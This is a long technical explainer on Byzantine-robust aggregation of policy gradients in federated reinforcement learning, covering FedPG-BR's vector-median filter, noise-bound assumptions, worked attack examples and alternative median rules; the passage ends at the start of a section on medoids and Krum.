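# Byzantine-Robust Aggregation of Policy Gradients in Federated Reinforcement Learning: Vector Medians and Filtering Thresholds

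## How agents and a server learn a policy together, and how false gradients spoil it

In federated reinforcement learning, several agents train one shared decision-making policy without pooling their experience. Each agent tries the current policy in its own environment, estimates how the policy should change, and sends that estimate, a long vector of numbers, to a central server. The server combines the vectors and updates the policy. The obvious way to combine them is to average them, but a single agent can ruin the average by sending a false vector. Byzantine-robust aggregation rules are designed to give a usable update even when some agents are broken or hostile.

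The main algorithm in this field is FedPG-BR (Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Resilience), which Fan, Ma and colleagues introduced in *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2021). One of their motivating cases is a group of hospitals that want a policy for clinical decisions. Each hospital has a limited number of admission records, cannot generate more at will, and is not allowed to share them. FedPG-BR lets such a group learn a policy together, and the server discards gradient vectors that lie too far from the majority.

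### The policy gradient and why estimates of it are noisy

In reinforcement learning an agent observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ and finds itself in a new state. A policy $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The parameter vector $\theta$ is typically the set of weights of a neural network. A trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions in one episode of $H$ steps, and its return is the sum of its rewards with later ones counted for less:

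$$\mathcal{R}(\tau)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\,\mathcal{R}(s_h,a_h).$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as the same reward received now. Both the policy and the environment involve chance, so the goal is to maximise the expected return $J(\theta)$. Its gradient $\nabla J(\theta)$, called the policy gradient, points in the direction in parameter space that increases expected return fastest. Learning consists of repeated small steps $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla J(\theta)$ with step size $\eta$.

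No agent can compute this gradient exactly, because it is an average over every trajectory that could occur. It can, however, estimate the gradient from trajectories it has sampled. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ for any probability $p$,

$$\nabla J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{R}(\tau)\,\nabla\log p(\tau\mid\theta)\big].$$

The probability of a trajectory is a product of the initial-state probability, the environment's transition probabilities and the policy's action probabilities. Only the last of these depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla\log p(\tau\mid\theta)$ reduces to $\sum_h\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)$. The agent can calculate that sum without knowing how its environment works. The REINFORCE estimator, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the identity directly to one trajectory:

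$$g(\tau\mid\theta)=\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid s_h)\Big]\Big[\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h\mathcal{R}(s_h,a_h)-b\Big].$$

Here $b$ is a baseline, a constant that the agent subtracts to reduce noise. REINFORCE multiplies the term for every action by the whole return, including rewards that arrived before the action. An action cannot affect the past, so those products average to zero and contribute only noise. The GPOMDP estimator leaves them out:

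$$g(\tau\mid\theta)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{h}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big]\big(\gamma^h\mathcal{R}(s_h,a_h)-b_h\big).$$

(The name comes from Baxter and Bartlett, in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), where the algorithm gave a biased estimate for a different objective, the long-run average reward. The episodic form above is unbiased.)

GPOMDP can have much lower variance than REINFORCE. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) derives a variance bound for REINFORCE that keeps growing with episode length, and one for GPOMDP that stays finite however long the episode is. Both bounds are inversely proportional to the number of trajectories. Even so, *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient* (Paczolay, Papini and colleagues, 2026) calls the variance of GPOMDP "infamously large".

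A small example shows how large this noise can be. Suppose an episode has one step and two actions, left and right. Going left earns a reward of 11 and going right earns 10. A single parameter sets the probability of going left through a logistic curve, and that probability is currently one half. The true gradient is 0.25, in favour of left. But an agent that goes left gets the estimate $\tfrac12\times 11=5.5$, and one that goes right gets $-\tfrac12\times 10=-5$. Averaging 100 episodes leaves a standard deviation of about 0.53, twice the size of the gradient, so roughly three in ten of these averages have the wrong sign. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the reward would remove the noise, since both actions would then give exactly 0.25. Real problems have many states and long chains of chance events, and no baseline removes all the noise there.

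### One round of federated policy gradient

Averaging over more trajectories reduces noise, and federation provides more trajectories to average. In the setting of Fan and colleagues, each of the $K$ agents has its own copy of the same environment.

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters $\theta$ to all agents.
2. Agent $k$ runs the policy $\pi_\theta$ in its own copy of the environment and samples $B$ trajectories $\tau_{k,1},\dots,\tau_{k,B}$.
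3. The agent computes one averaged gradient estimate, $\mu_k=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}g(\tau_{k,i}\mid\theta)$, by REINFORCE or GPOMDP, and sends it to the server.
4. The server combines $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_K$ into a single vector, updates $\theta$ and begins the next round.

If every agent is honest, the natural choice in step 4 is the mean $\bar\mu=\frac1K\sum_k\mu_k$. All the $\mu_k$ are independent estimates of the same gradient at the same $\theta$, so the variance of the mean is $1/K$ of the variance of one agent's estimate. Ten agents get the accuracy of ten times the data at no extra sampling cost to any of them. (In FedPG-BR the server also has a copy of the environment, and after combining the vectors it takes several further steps with trajectories of its own, a form of variance reduction.)

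The trajectories never leave the agents, and the agents do not communicate with one another. This protects privacy less than it may seem to, since *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (He and Anle, 2025) reconstructed private training data from shared gradients, though these were gradients of a value function.

Much of federated learning works differently at step 3. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the term "federated learning", describes both variants. In FederatedSGD, each client sends a gradient. In FederatedAveraging, each client trains locally, often for many steps, and sends its updated parameters, which reduces communication. The two algorithms are the same if every client takes exactly one gradient step on all its data. Federated reinforcement learning uses both approaches.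 For example, in *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids*, a 2026 design for power grids, each agent runs a local training routine and uploads the change in its parameters.

Whether agents send gradients or parameters affects how the server can filter the vectors. Gradients that all agents compute at the same $\theta$ should cluster around one point, and the server can estimate how tight that cluster should be. After many local steps, the agents' parameters have drifted along separate paths, so part of the distance between two honest agents' parameters comes from this drift.

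### Byzantine agents

The word "Byzantine" comes from distributed computing. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger. Loyal generals follow an agreed algorithm, but some of the generals are traitors who "may do anything they wish". The traitors represent faulty components in a computer system that send wrong and conflicting information instead of simply stopping.

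A Byzantine agent in federated learning is one that may send the server any vector. It may be a robot with a hardware fault, a hospital with inaccurate records or an attacker, and a rule that tolerates arbitrary vectors handles all of these. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out a strict version in which Byzantine agents know the server's rule, know the vectors the honest agents are about to send, and can coordinate. Fan and colleagues add that an agent may be Byzantine in some rounds and honest in others, and they assume that the fraction $\alpha$ of Byzantine agents is below one half.

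Federated learning avoids a difficulty that the Byzantine generals faced, which is that a traitor can tell one general to attack and another to retreat. Because of this, Lamport and colleagues proved, generals using unsigned messages can reach agreement only if more than two-thirds of them are loyal. A federated agent sends one vector to one server that everyone trusts, so nobody has to reconcile conflicting versions of the same message. This trust is an assumption. Blanchard and colleagues make it too, and note that standard replication techniques could protect against a server that fails.

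The server has only the $K$ vectors of the current round and cannot inspect the trajectories behind them. It also keeps no history of any agent, so it treats an agent that sent nonsense in the last round like any other. For the same reason, an agent cannot build up a good reputation and then exploit it in an attack.

### One false vector is enough

Suppose agents $1$ to $K-1$ are honest, and agent $K$ wants the server to step in the direction of some vector $u$ of its own choosing. It sends

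$$v=K u-\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mu_k .$$

The server takes the mean and gets

$$\frac1K\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\mu_k+v\Big)=\frac1K\,K u=u .$$

If two honest agents send the estimates $(1,\,0)$ and $(0.8,\,0.2)$, a third agent can make the average $(-5,\,0)$ by sending $(-16.8,\,-0.2)$. That average points roughly opposite to both honest estimates. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single attacker can likewise force any weighted sum with non-zero weights to a target of its choice, because it can subtract the other agents' weighted contributions from the target and divide by its own weight. Unequal weights are therefore no defence unless the attacker's weight is zero, and to assign that weight the server must already know which agent is the attacker.

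The exact result requires agent $K$ to know the other vectors. Ignorance helps the server less than one might hope. The attacker can follow the protocol privately, obtain its own honest estimate $\hat\mu$, and send $Ku-(K-1)\hat\mu$. If $m$ is the mean of the honest vectors, the server's average comes out as

$$u+\frac{K-1}{K}\,(m-\hat\mu),$$

which misses the target only by sampling noise.

A lone attacker has to send a conspicuous vector when $K$ is large, since $v$ grows with $K$, but attackers in a group can each send a smaller one. If we ignore noise, every honest agent sends the true gradient $g$. To cancel the honest agents, each member of a Byzantine fraction $\alpha$ must then send $-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,g$, which is about $-2.33\,g$ for three attackers among ten. In one of the attacks that Fan and colleagues simulated, three agents in ten send $-2.5$ times their correct gradient.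 The ten vectors then sum to $7g - 7.5g = -0.5\,g$, so the server averages them to $-0.05\,g$ and takes a small step that lowers the expected return. A vector 2.5 times the correct length might look suspicious if the honest gradients agreed closely, but policy gradients seldom do.

### What changes when the problem is reinforcement learning

Robust aggregation began in supervised learning, where a model learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. Fan and colleagues give three reasons, some stronger than others, why those methods do not apply directly to reinforcement learning.

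In reinforcement learning the policy generates the data, so one accepted false gradient changes the trajectories that all the honest agents collect in the next round, whereas a bad update in supervised learning damages the model but leaves the training examples unchanged. Trajectories from an earlier policy also give a biased gradient for the current one unless the algorithm corrects for the mismatch with importance weights. Within a single round, though, the changing data does not affect the filter, because every honest agent samples from the same $\theta$ and the honest vectors are independent draws with a common mean. Blanchard and colleagues made the same assumption for supervised learning, which is why a filter from that literature can work here.

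The objective $J(\theta)$ is also non-concave, so it can have many separate peaks and flat regions, and following the gradient uphill may not lead to the best policy. Fan and colleagues therefore aim for an ε-stationary point, a policy at which $\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\le\varepsilon$. This lets an attacker do subtler harm than openly disrupting training. The threat model in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Wang and Gong, 2025) includes an attacker who pushes the shared policy towards a bad optimum, where training converges and appears normal. Non-concavity also arises outside reinforcement learning, for example when a neural network is trained on labelled photographs.

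Noise is the most serious of the three. In the left-or-right example above, about three in ten honest agents would report a gradient with the wrong sign after 100 episodes each, and a server that discarded every agent that disagreed with the majority would discard them too. Maity and Mitra (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Trajectories*, faced the same problem in federated Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action instead of following a gradient. Random sampling can make honest agents' estimates look quite different, so the server has to distinguish statistical uncertainty from sabotage.

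Byzantine agents can hide within that spread. Let $s$ be the typical distance between an honest agent's estimate and the true gradient. If all Byzantine agents send vectors at distance $s$ from the true gradient, in the same direction, no test of distance from the true gradient can reject them without also rejecting many honest agents. Honest errors point in different directions and largely cancel when averaged, but the Byzantine errors add up. In a plain average over 100 agents, honest noise is about $s/10$, while twenty colluding agents shift the result by $s/5$. Adding more agents reduces the honest noise but not the shift, as long as the Byzantine fraction stays the same. Sampling more trajectories per agent reduces the shift too, because it makes $s$ smaller.

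## Why most agents must be honest and their noise bounded

The server in FedPG-BR evaluates each gradient estimate by how close it lies to the others. This works only if most agents are honest and their estimates lie reasonably close together, and Fan and colleagues assume both. Any server that receives only the agents' vectors needs an honest majority. The bound on noise is a modelling choice, and real policy gradients fit it poorly.

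### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose agents 1 to 5 send vectors near some $g$ and agents 6 to 10 send vectors near $-g$. The true gradient could be $g$, with agents 6 to 10 Byzantine, or $-g$, with agents 1 to 5 Byzantine. The server receives the same ten vectors in both cases, so a rule that uses only these vectors must produce the same output $v$. If $v$ has a positive component along $g$, a small step along $v$ raises the expected return when the true gradient is $g$ and lowers it when the true gradient is $-g$. If the component is negative, the reverse happens. The only safe output is one with no component along $g$, such as zero, but a zero output leaves the policy unchanged. Choosing a group by coin toss produces a step in the wrong direction half the time.

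This situation is realistic. In the left-or-right example, where left earns 11 and right earns 10, the gradient is 0.25, and it would be −0.25 if the rewards were swapped. Byzantine agents can follow the protocol faithfully in an invented environment with the swapped rewards. Their estimates are then as noisy as honest ones, so no statistical test on the vectors can expose them. Remembering earlier rounds would not help the server, since the Byzantine agents can do the same in every round.

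The tie breaks once honest agents outnumber Byzantine ones. At least $(1-\alpha)K$ agents are honest, which is more than $K/2$ whenever $\alpha<\tfrac12$. With ten agents, at least six are then honest and at most four are Byzantine. In one passage, Fan and colleagues say they assume that at least half of the agents are good, which is slightly too weak because five out of ten gives the tie above. The filter looks for a vector with more than half of all the vectors near it. Four attackers are too few to meet this condition alone, but six honest agents can meet it if their noise is small enough.

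Dividing the agents into groups does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues train a separate policy in each group and then combine the policies' actions. For continuous actions, their guarantee holds only if there are fewer than half as many malicious agents as groups, since in the worst case each attacker corrupts a different group. With thirty agents in five groups, the guarantee therefore holds for at most two attackers.

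### What the server does with α

The server cannot tell from the vectors how many agents are Byzantine, so someone must give it a value for $\alpha$. The aggregation step uses this value only to check whether the filter has accepted enough agents. The server first filters with a narrow radius. If it accepts fewer than $(1-\alpha)K$ agents, it discards the result and repeats the procedure with a wider radius of $2\sigma$. Khanduri, Bulusu and colleagues, whose filter helped inspire this one, explain the check in *Byzantine Resilient Non-Convex SVRG with Distributed Batch Gradient Computations* (2019). At least $(1-\alpha)K$ agents are honest, so a smaller accepted set must be missing some of them, and with bad luck it could even be empty.

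In their experiments with three Byzantine agents among ten, Fan and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.3, which matched the true fraction of attackers. An operator would have to guess this fraction. Suppose three of the ten agents are Byzantine but $\alpha$ is set to 0.1, so the server's threshold is nine accepted agents. If the narrow filter correctly rejects all three attackers, only seven agents remain, and the server switches to the wider radius even though the filter worked. The wider radius gives attackers more room, and they can trigger the switch deliberately. Two can send absurd vectors to lower the count while the third sends a harmful vector just inside the wider radius.

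Now suppose the server uses $\alpha=0.4$ when only one agent is Byzantine. It needs only six accepted agents, so the narrow filter can drop three of the nine honest ones without triggering the wider radius, and the server loses data it could have used. Setting $\alpha$ too high is probably safer than setting it too low, at least when the narrow radius is large enough that it seldom drops an honest agent.

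### A server with evidence of its own

The server can tell the two worlds apart if it can check the gradient with its own estimate. If that estimate clearly pointed along $g$, the server could reject every report of $-g$, even if nine of the ten agents sent it.

This idea is well established in supervised learning. In *FLTrust* (2020), the server collects a small clean training set, called the root dataset, and uses it to decide how much to trust the clients. In tests on six datasets, the method withstood a large fraction of malicious clients, including ones that adapted their attack to it, and produced models as good as those from plain averaging without an attack. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also computes its reference direction from a root dataset, and stresses that this is a small seed set, not a collection of the clients' private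 data. However, *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) argues that a root dataset is hard to obtain in a large distributed system.

In reinforcement learning, a server with a copy of the environment can generate trusted data at any time. FedPG-BR's server already samples about as many trajectories per round as one agent does, since it takes $B/b$ steps of its own on average and samples $b$ trajectories for each, but it does this only after the filter has run. To check the agents' gradients, it would need its own gradient estimate at the broadcast policy before aggregating. Sampling another $B$ trajectories would provide one, but would roughly double the server's sampling. A simulator is easy to copy, but in the hospital example the server would need its own patients to generate trajectories.

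Ma, Rathi and Etesami (2023), in *Local Environment Poisoning Attacks on Federated Reinforcement Learning*, used server samples to judge agents. Their agents train locally and send whole policies to the server, and the attacker falsifies its own agent's rewards during training. As a defence, the server runs each policy for ten episodes, then averages the policies, weighting each by its share of the total mean reward. They tested this with two agents, one of them poisoned, so there was no honest majority. The defence raised the poisoned system's rewards, but they remained significantly below those of clean training, and HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, was still vulnerable.

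Part of the trouble may lie in the weights, which are proportional to each policy's return. If the honest policy earns 200 and the poisoned one 50, the poisoned policy still gets a fifth of the weight. With negative rewards, the worse policy counts for more, so policies that earn −100 and −300 get weights of one quarter and three quarters. Testing gradients on a trusted sample would also be harder than testing trained policies, because one small gradient step changes the return very little and the noise in ten episodes could easily hide the difference.

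### The noise assumption

Fan and colleagues assume that there is a constant $\sigma$ such that

$$\|g(\tau\mid\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\|\le\sigma$$

for every trajectory $\tau$ that the policy $\pi_\theta$ can produce, and for every policy $\pi_\theta$. They call this an assumption of bounded variance, but it is much stronger, since it allows no exceptions.

If every single-trajectory estimate lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, so does the average $\mu_k$ that an honest agent sends. For any two honest agents $j$ and $k$, the triangle inequality then gives

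$$\|\mu_j-\mu_k\|\le\|\mu_j-\nabla J(\theta)\|+\|\nabla J(\theta)-\mu_k\|\le 2\sigma.$$

The left-or-right example reaches this limit. Its two possible single-episode estimates, 5.5 and −5, are each 5.25 from the true gradient and 10.5 from each other. Averages over larger batches are usually much closer together, which makes the narrow radius possible.

Because the noise is bounded, all honest vectors lie within $2\sigma$ of one another, and because most agents are honest, every honest vector has more than half of all the vectors within $2\sigma$ of it. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave this argument for supervised learning. If the server computed its own trusted estimate at the broadcast policy, that estimate would also lie within $2\sigma$ of every honest vector, and the server could reject anything farther away without knowing $\alpha$.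 Attackers' vectors within that distance would remain, however, and if they were the majority, their shared error would dominate the average.

### A sure bound is not a variance bound

The more usual assumption in stochastic optimisation bounds only the average squared error, $\mathbb{E}\|g(\tau\mid\theta)-\nabla J(\theta)\|^2\le\sigma^2$. Single estimates can then be arbitrarily far from the true gradient, as long as this happens rarely.

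Policy gradients naturally produce such rare, distant estimates. Suppose the policy in the left-or-right example goes left only 1% of the time. The true gradient is about 0.01. An episode that goes right gives an estimate of −0.1, and one that goes left gives about 10.9. The standard deviation is only 1.1, but a bound that holds for every episode must be about ten times as large to cover the rare one. Since the assumption covers every policy, including those that almost never go left, $\sigma$ must be 11.

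With only a variance bound, the $2\sigma$ guarantee fails. An average over 16 trajectories could lie more than $\sigma$ from the truth with probability up to 1/16. Among seven honest agents sampling independently, the chance that at least one does could exceed a third.

Alistarh and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than necessary. A competing method by Yin and colleagues needs only bounded variance and skewness, and Alistarh and colleagues leave extending their own algorithm to bounded skewness for future work. Khanduri and colleagues point out that a bound on the expected distance is enough when $\alpha=0$, meaning there are no Byzantine agents. Fan and colleagues repeat that their assumption may be relaxed in this way but leave out the condition. The condition matters because the filter relies on every honest vector being close to the others, which a bound on the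 expected distance does not guarantee.

### Half a million against 0.06

One way to find a valid $\sigma$ is to work out the worst case. Fan and colleagues also assume that $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ never exceeds a length $G$ and that no reward exceeds $R$. A single-trajectory estimate then has length at most

$$C_g=\frac{HG\,(R+|C_b|)}{1-\gamma},$$

where $C_b$ is the baseline. The true gradient is an average of such estimates and obeys the same limit, so $\sigma=2C_g$ is always large enough.

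The experiments on CartPole, a standard test in which the policy balances a pole on a moving cart, used $H=500$ and $\gamma=0.999$, with a reward of 1 per step. With $G=1$ for illustration and no baseline, $C_g$ is 500,000 and $\sigma$ is 1,000,000. A filter with that $\sigma$ would let almost any attack through; the experiments used 0.06 instead.

Some of the gap arises because the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up rewards over an endless episode. Summing GPOMDP's terms over 500 steps instead lowers the limit to about 90,000. An estimate could reach that limit only if $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ had its maximum length and pointed the same way at every step. But these vectors average to zero in each state, so they largely cancel, and the sum of 500 of them is typically only about $\sqrt{500}\approx 22$ times as long as one.

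The server estimated the 0.06 from a sample, and a sample cannot prove that the noise never exceeds a bound. With the policy that goes left 1% of the time, a batch of 16 episodes has about an 85% chance of containing no left turn. All 16 estimates are then −0.1, and a server that measured the noise by their spread would estimate it as zero. The server also needs a new estimate for each task, because multiplying all the rewards by ten multiplies $\sigma$ by ten. For HalfCheetah the value was 0.9.

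### Policies with unbounded or heavy-tailed noise

HalfCheetah has no finite worst case. The policy draws each action $a$ from a Gaussian with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $m$ is $(a-m)/s^2$. This derivative has no upper limit because a Gaussian can produce any action. Fan and colleagues suggest that $\sigma$ may still be bounded in continuous control if the environment is Lipschitz continuous, meaning roughly that small changes in state or action have small effects. That condition restricts the environment but does not limit this derivative.

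Extreme actions are a minor problem in practice. Ten agents that each sample about 48 trajectories of 500 steps, with six action dimensions, make 1.4 million draws per round. About one of these draws falls more than five standard deviations from the mean, and it has little influence on a sum over 500 steps. A shrinking $s$ is more worrying because the typical size of the derivative is $1/s$. If training makes the policy less random, a $\sigma$ measured early on may be too small later.

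Experiments also suggest that noise can change during training. Garg, Zhanson and colleagues (2021), in *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients*, looked for heavy tails in the gradients of two popular policy gradient algorithms, PPO and A2C, on eight simulated control tasks. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls only as a power of $t$, like $t^{-a}$. Its moments of order $a$ and above are then infinite, so it has no finite variance when $a\le 2$. They measured the kurtosis of the gradients' lengths, which is high when a few values are much larger than the rest. The kurtosis rose during training, even for gradients computed at the same policy that had collected the data, as FedPG-BR's agents compute theirs.

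FedPG-BR matches this setting only partly. At those steps, Garg and colleagues traced the heavy tails to the advantage estimates, which measure how much better an action turned out than a learned value function predicted. REINFORCE and GPOMDP instead use the returns directly, whose tails grew only slightly heavier. When PPO reuses old data, the ratio of an action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one also contributes to the heavy tails. FedPG-BR's agents do not use such ratios, but the server does in its own later steps.

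Some designers deliberately choose heavy-tailed policies. *On the Sample Complexity and Metastability of Heavy-tailed Policy Search* (2021) replaces the Gaussian with distributions that produce extreme actions more often, and reports that this makes the gradient noise heavy-tailed too. In robotics tasks where rewards are rare, *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Continuous Control Robotics via Heavy-Tailed Policies* (2022) found that switching to such a policy alone made training unstable because gradient estimates varied so much between samples, and added a form of momentum to steady them. If $\sigma$ were large enough to cover the rare, extreme estimates from such a policy, attackers could send badly distorted gradients that still passed the filter.

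A smaller $\sigma$ also has a drawback, because an honest outlier may carry information that no other agent has. With the policy that goes left 1% of the time, only an agent that went left has seen the better reward. If the server rejects that agent's estimate for being too far from the rest, the remaining estimates average −0.1, and the policy moves further towards the worse action.

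## Choosing a trustworthy vector: the vector median and its alternatives

If most agents are honest and their noise is bounded, more than half of the vectors the server receives lie within $2\sigma$ of one another, but the server cannot identify them in advance. To decide which vectors to reject, it needs a reference point from which to measure distances. The plain average is useless because a single attacker can move it anywhere. FedPG-BR uses one of the received vectors, which it chooses with a test that Alistarh and colleagues devised for supervised learning.

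### The vector median

The median of a list of numbers is the one in the middle, but vectors have no natural order and so no middle in that sense. Alistarh and colleagues use closeness instead of order. They call a received vector $\mu_i$ a vector median if more than half of all received vectors, itself included, lie within $2\sigma$ of it:

$$\big|\{j:\|\mu_j-\mu_i\|\le 2\sigma\}\big|>\frac K2 .$$

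The distance $2\sigma$ is the selection radius. A round can have many vector medians, and the definition allows any of them. Two properties make the vector median useful, and both have short proofs.

Every honest vector is a vector median because, under the two assumptions, honest vectors are at most $2\sigma$ apart and make up more than half of the total.

**Every vector median lies within $3\sigma$ of the true gradient.** More than $K/2$ vectors lie within $2\sigma$ of a vector median $v$, and fewer than $K/2$ vectors are Byzantine. At least one of the neighbours, say $\mu_j$, is therefore honest, and

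$$\|v-\nabla J(\theta)\|\le\|v-\mu_j\|+\|\mu_j-\nabla J(\theta)\|\le 2\sigma+\sigma=3\sigma .$$

The second proof does not assume that $v$ is honest. A Byzantine vector can also pass the test, and the server learns only that a passing vector is not too far off.

How useful this property is depends on $\sigma$. In the left-or-right example, single-episode estimates have $\sigma=5.25$ and the true gradient is 0.25, so a vector median could be off by 15.75, or 63 times the gradient. The property still rules out the very large vectors that can ruin a plain average, but it does not ensure that a vector median points in a direction that increases the expected return. To ensure that, the agents must average enough trajectories to make a much smaller radius safe.

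### The cost of finding one

Testing one vector means computing its distance to the $K-1$ others, which takes about $Kd$ arithmetic operations for vectors with $d$ entries. Alistarh and colleagues suggest that the server pick a vector at random, test it, and try again if it fails. At least $(1-\alpha)K$ vectors pass, so the expected number of tries is at most $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is less than two. With a thousand agents, the server would compute fewer than 2,000 distances on average, compared with 499,500 for all pairs.

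However, the server may pick an attacker's vector, which happens with probability $\alpha$ if every Byzantine vector qualifies. Alistarh and colleagues can accept this risk because their proofs hold for any vector median and their algorithm has further checks. The algorithm also adds up the gradients each machine has sent since the start, finds a vector median of those sums, and permanently excludes any machine whose sum is too far from it. FedPG-BR keeps no such history, so it depends more on the vector it chooses in each round.

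### FedPG-BR's reference vector

Fan and colleagues find all the vector medians instead of stopping at the first. The server

1. tests every received vector and collects those that pass in a candidate set;
2. computes the mean of the candidates;
3. takes the candidate nearest to that mean as the reference vector.

They call the result the "Mean of Median". It is a received vector, not the mean itself. (The server first does all this with a narrower selection radius, and uses $2\sigma$ only as a fallback.)

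Collecting every candidate requires all $K(K-1)/2$ distances, but these are quick to compute together. Since $\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2x\cdot y$, one matrix multiplication gives all the products $x\cdot y$. With ten agents there are only 45 distances, and sampling the trajectories almost certainly takes far longer than computing them.

The mean of the candidates has a better guarantee than a single candidate does. Honest candidates are at most $\sigma$ from the true gradient and Byzantine ones at most $3\sigma$. Even if every Byzantine vector qualifies, the mean is therefore off by at most

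$$(1-\alpha)\sigma+3\alpha\sigma=(1+2\alpha)\sigma<2\sigma .$$

This bound does not automatically apply to the candidate nearest to the mean. Fan and colleagues argue that this candidate lies within $\sigma$ of the true gradient, but their argument has a gap. Like any other vector median, it is certain only to lie within $3\sigma$.

### An example with five vectors

Suppose the true gradient is $(2,\,1)$ and $\sigma=1$. Three agents are honest and two are Byzantine. To qualify, a vector must have at least three of the five vectors, including itself, within distance 2.

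| Vector | Sender | Distance from true gradient | Vectors within 2 | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.8) | honest | 0.80 | 3 | yes |
| (3, 1) | honest | 1.00 | 4 | yes |
| (1.5, 0.5) | honest | 0.71 | 3 | yes |
| (4.5, 1) | Byzantine | 2.50 | 2 | no |
| (20, −20) | Byzantine | 27.66 | 1 | no |

The three honest vectors form the candidate set. Their mean is about $(2.17,\,1.1)$, and the nearest candidate is $(2,\,1.8)$, at distance 0.72, so it becomes the reference vector. Another candidate is closer to the true gradient $(1.5,\,0.5)$, but the server cannot determine this. The plain average of all five vectors is $(6.2,\,-3.14)$, which is 5.9 from the true gradient.

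The attackers could have chosen better vectors. If both had sent $(5,\,1)$, each attacker's vector would have qualified as a candidate, because itself, the other attacker's vector and the honest vector $(3,\,1)$ would all lie within distance 2 of it. The vector $(5,\,1)$ is exactly $3\sigma$ from the true gradient, so the bound in the second property cannot be improved. All five vectors would then be candidates, and a server that chose at random would pick an attacker's vector two times in five. FedPG-BR would compute the mean, $(3.3,\,1.06)$, and choose the honest vector $(3,\,1)$. The extra step helps here, although the attackers have still moved the reference vector towards their own.

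The outcome also depends on $\sigma$. With the original five vectors, setting $\sigma$ to 0.5 would leave no candidates, because even the two closest vectors are 1.28 apart. Setting it to 2 would add $(4.5,\,1)$ to the candidate set and change the reference vector to $(3,\,1)$.

### Medians that need no noise bound

Several older rules do not require $\sigma$. The simplest is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. In the example, the first entries are 1.5, 2, 3, 4.5 and 20, with median 3, and the second entries have median 1. The result, $(3,\,1)$, happens to be a vector that an agent sent.

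The coordinate-wise median can leave the policy unchanged even when nobody is attacking. Suppose three honest agents send $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. Their mean is $(1/3,1/3,1/3)$, but their coordinate-wise median is $(0,0,0)$. Policy gradients can look like this if the policy has separate parameters for each state and the agents have visited different states.

The geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point $y$, anywhere in space, with the smallest total distance to the received vectors:

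$$\operatorname*{argmin}_{y}\ \sum_{k=1}^{K}\|y-\mu_k\| .$$

For one-dimensional data, the geometric median is the ordinary median. It always lies in the convex hull of the received vectors, so it is a weighted average of them, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026). The coordinate-wise median in the three-vector example was outside the convex hull, since no weighted average of those vectors is zero. In the five-vector example, the geometric median is again $(3,\,1)$. The geometric median has no general formula, so the server has to approximate it iteratively, which can take a lot of computation at scale, according to *Spectral Sentinel* (2025).

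The geometric median resists attack because the honest agents outnumber the attackers. Moving $y$ a long way $D$ from the honest vectors adds roughly $D$ to its distance from each of them and saves at most $D$ on each Byzantine one. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, turn this into a bound. If $f=\alpha K$ agents are Byzantine, the geometric median's distance from the honest mean is at most

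$$\frac{2(K-f)}{K-2f}$$

times the honest vectors' average distance from that mean. Their proof works equally well with the true gradient in place of the honest mean. Under the assumption that every honest vector is within $\sigma$, the geometric median is then at most $3.5\sigma$ from the true gradient with three attackers among ten, and at most $6\sigma$ with four.

The vector median's bound of $3\sigma$ does not worsen in this way as $\alpha$ approaches one half. But the geometric median has the smaller bound when fewer than a quarter of the agents are Byzantine, and its bound depends on the average distance of honest vectors from the gradient. This is a considerable advantage when $\sigma$ has to be large to cover a few rare estimates, as it often does for policy gradients.

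### Medoids and Krum

A medoid is the received vector with the smallest total distance to the others. It is a geometric median restricted to the received vectors, and in the example it is also $(3,\,1)$.

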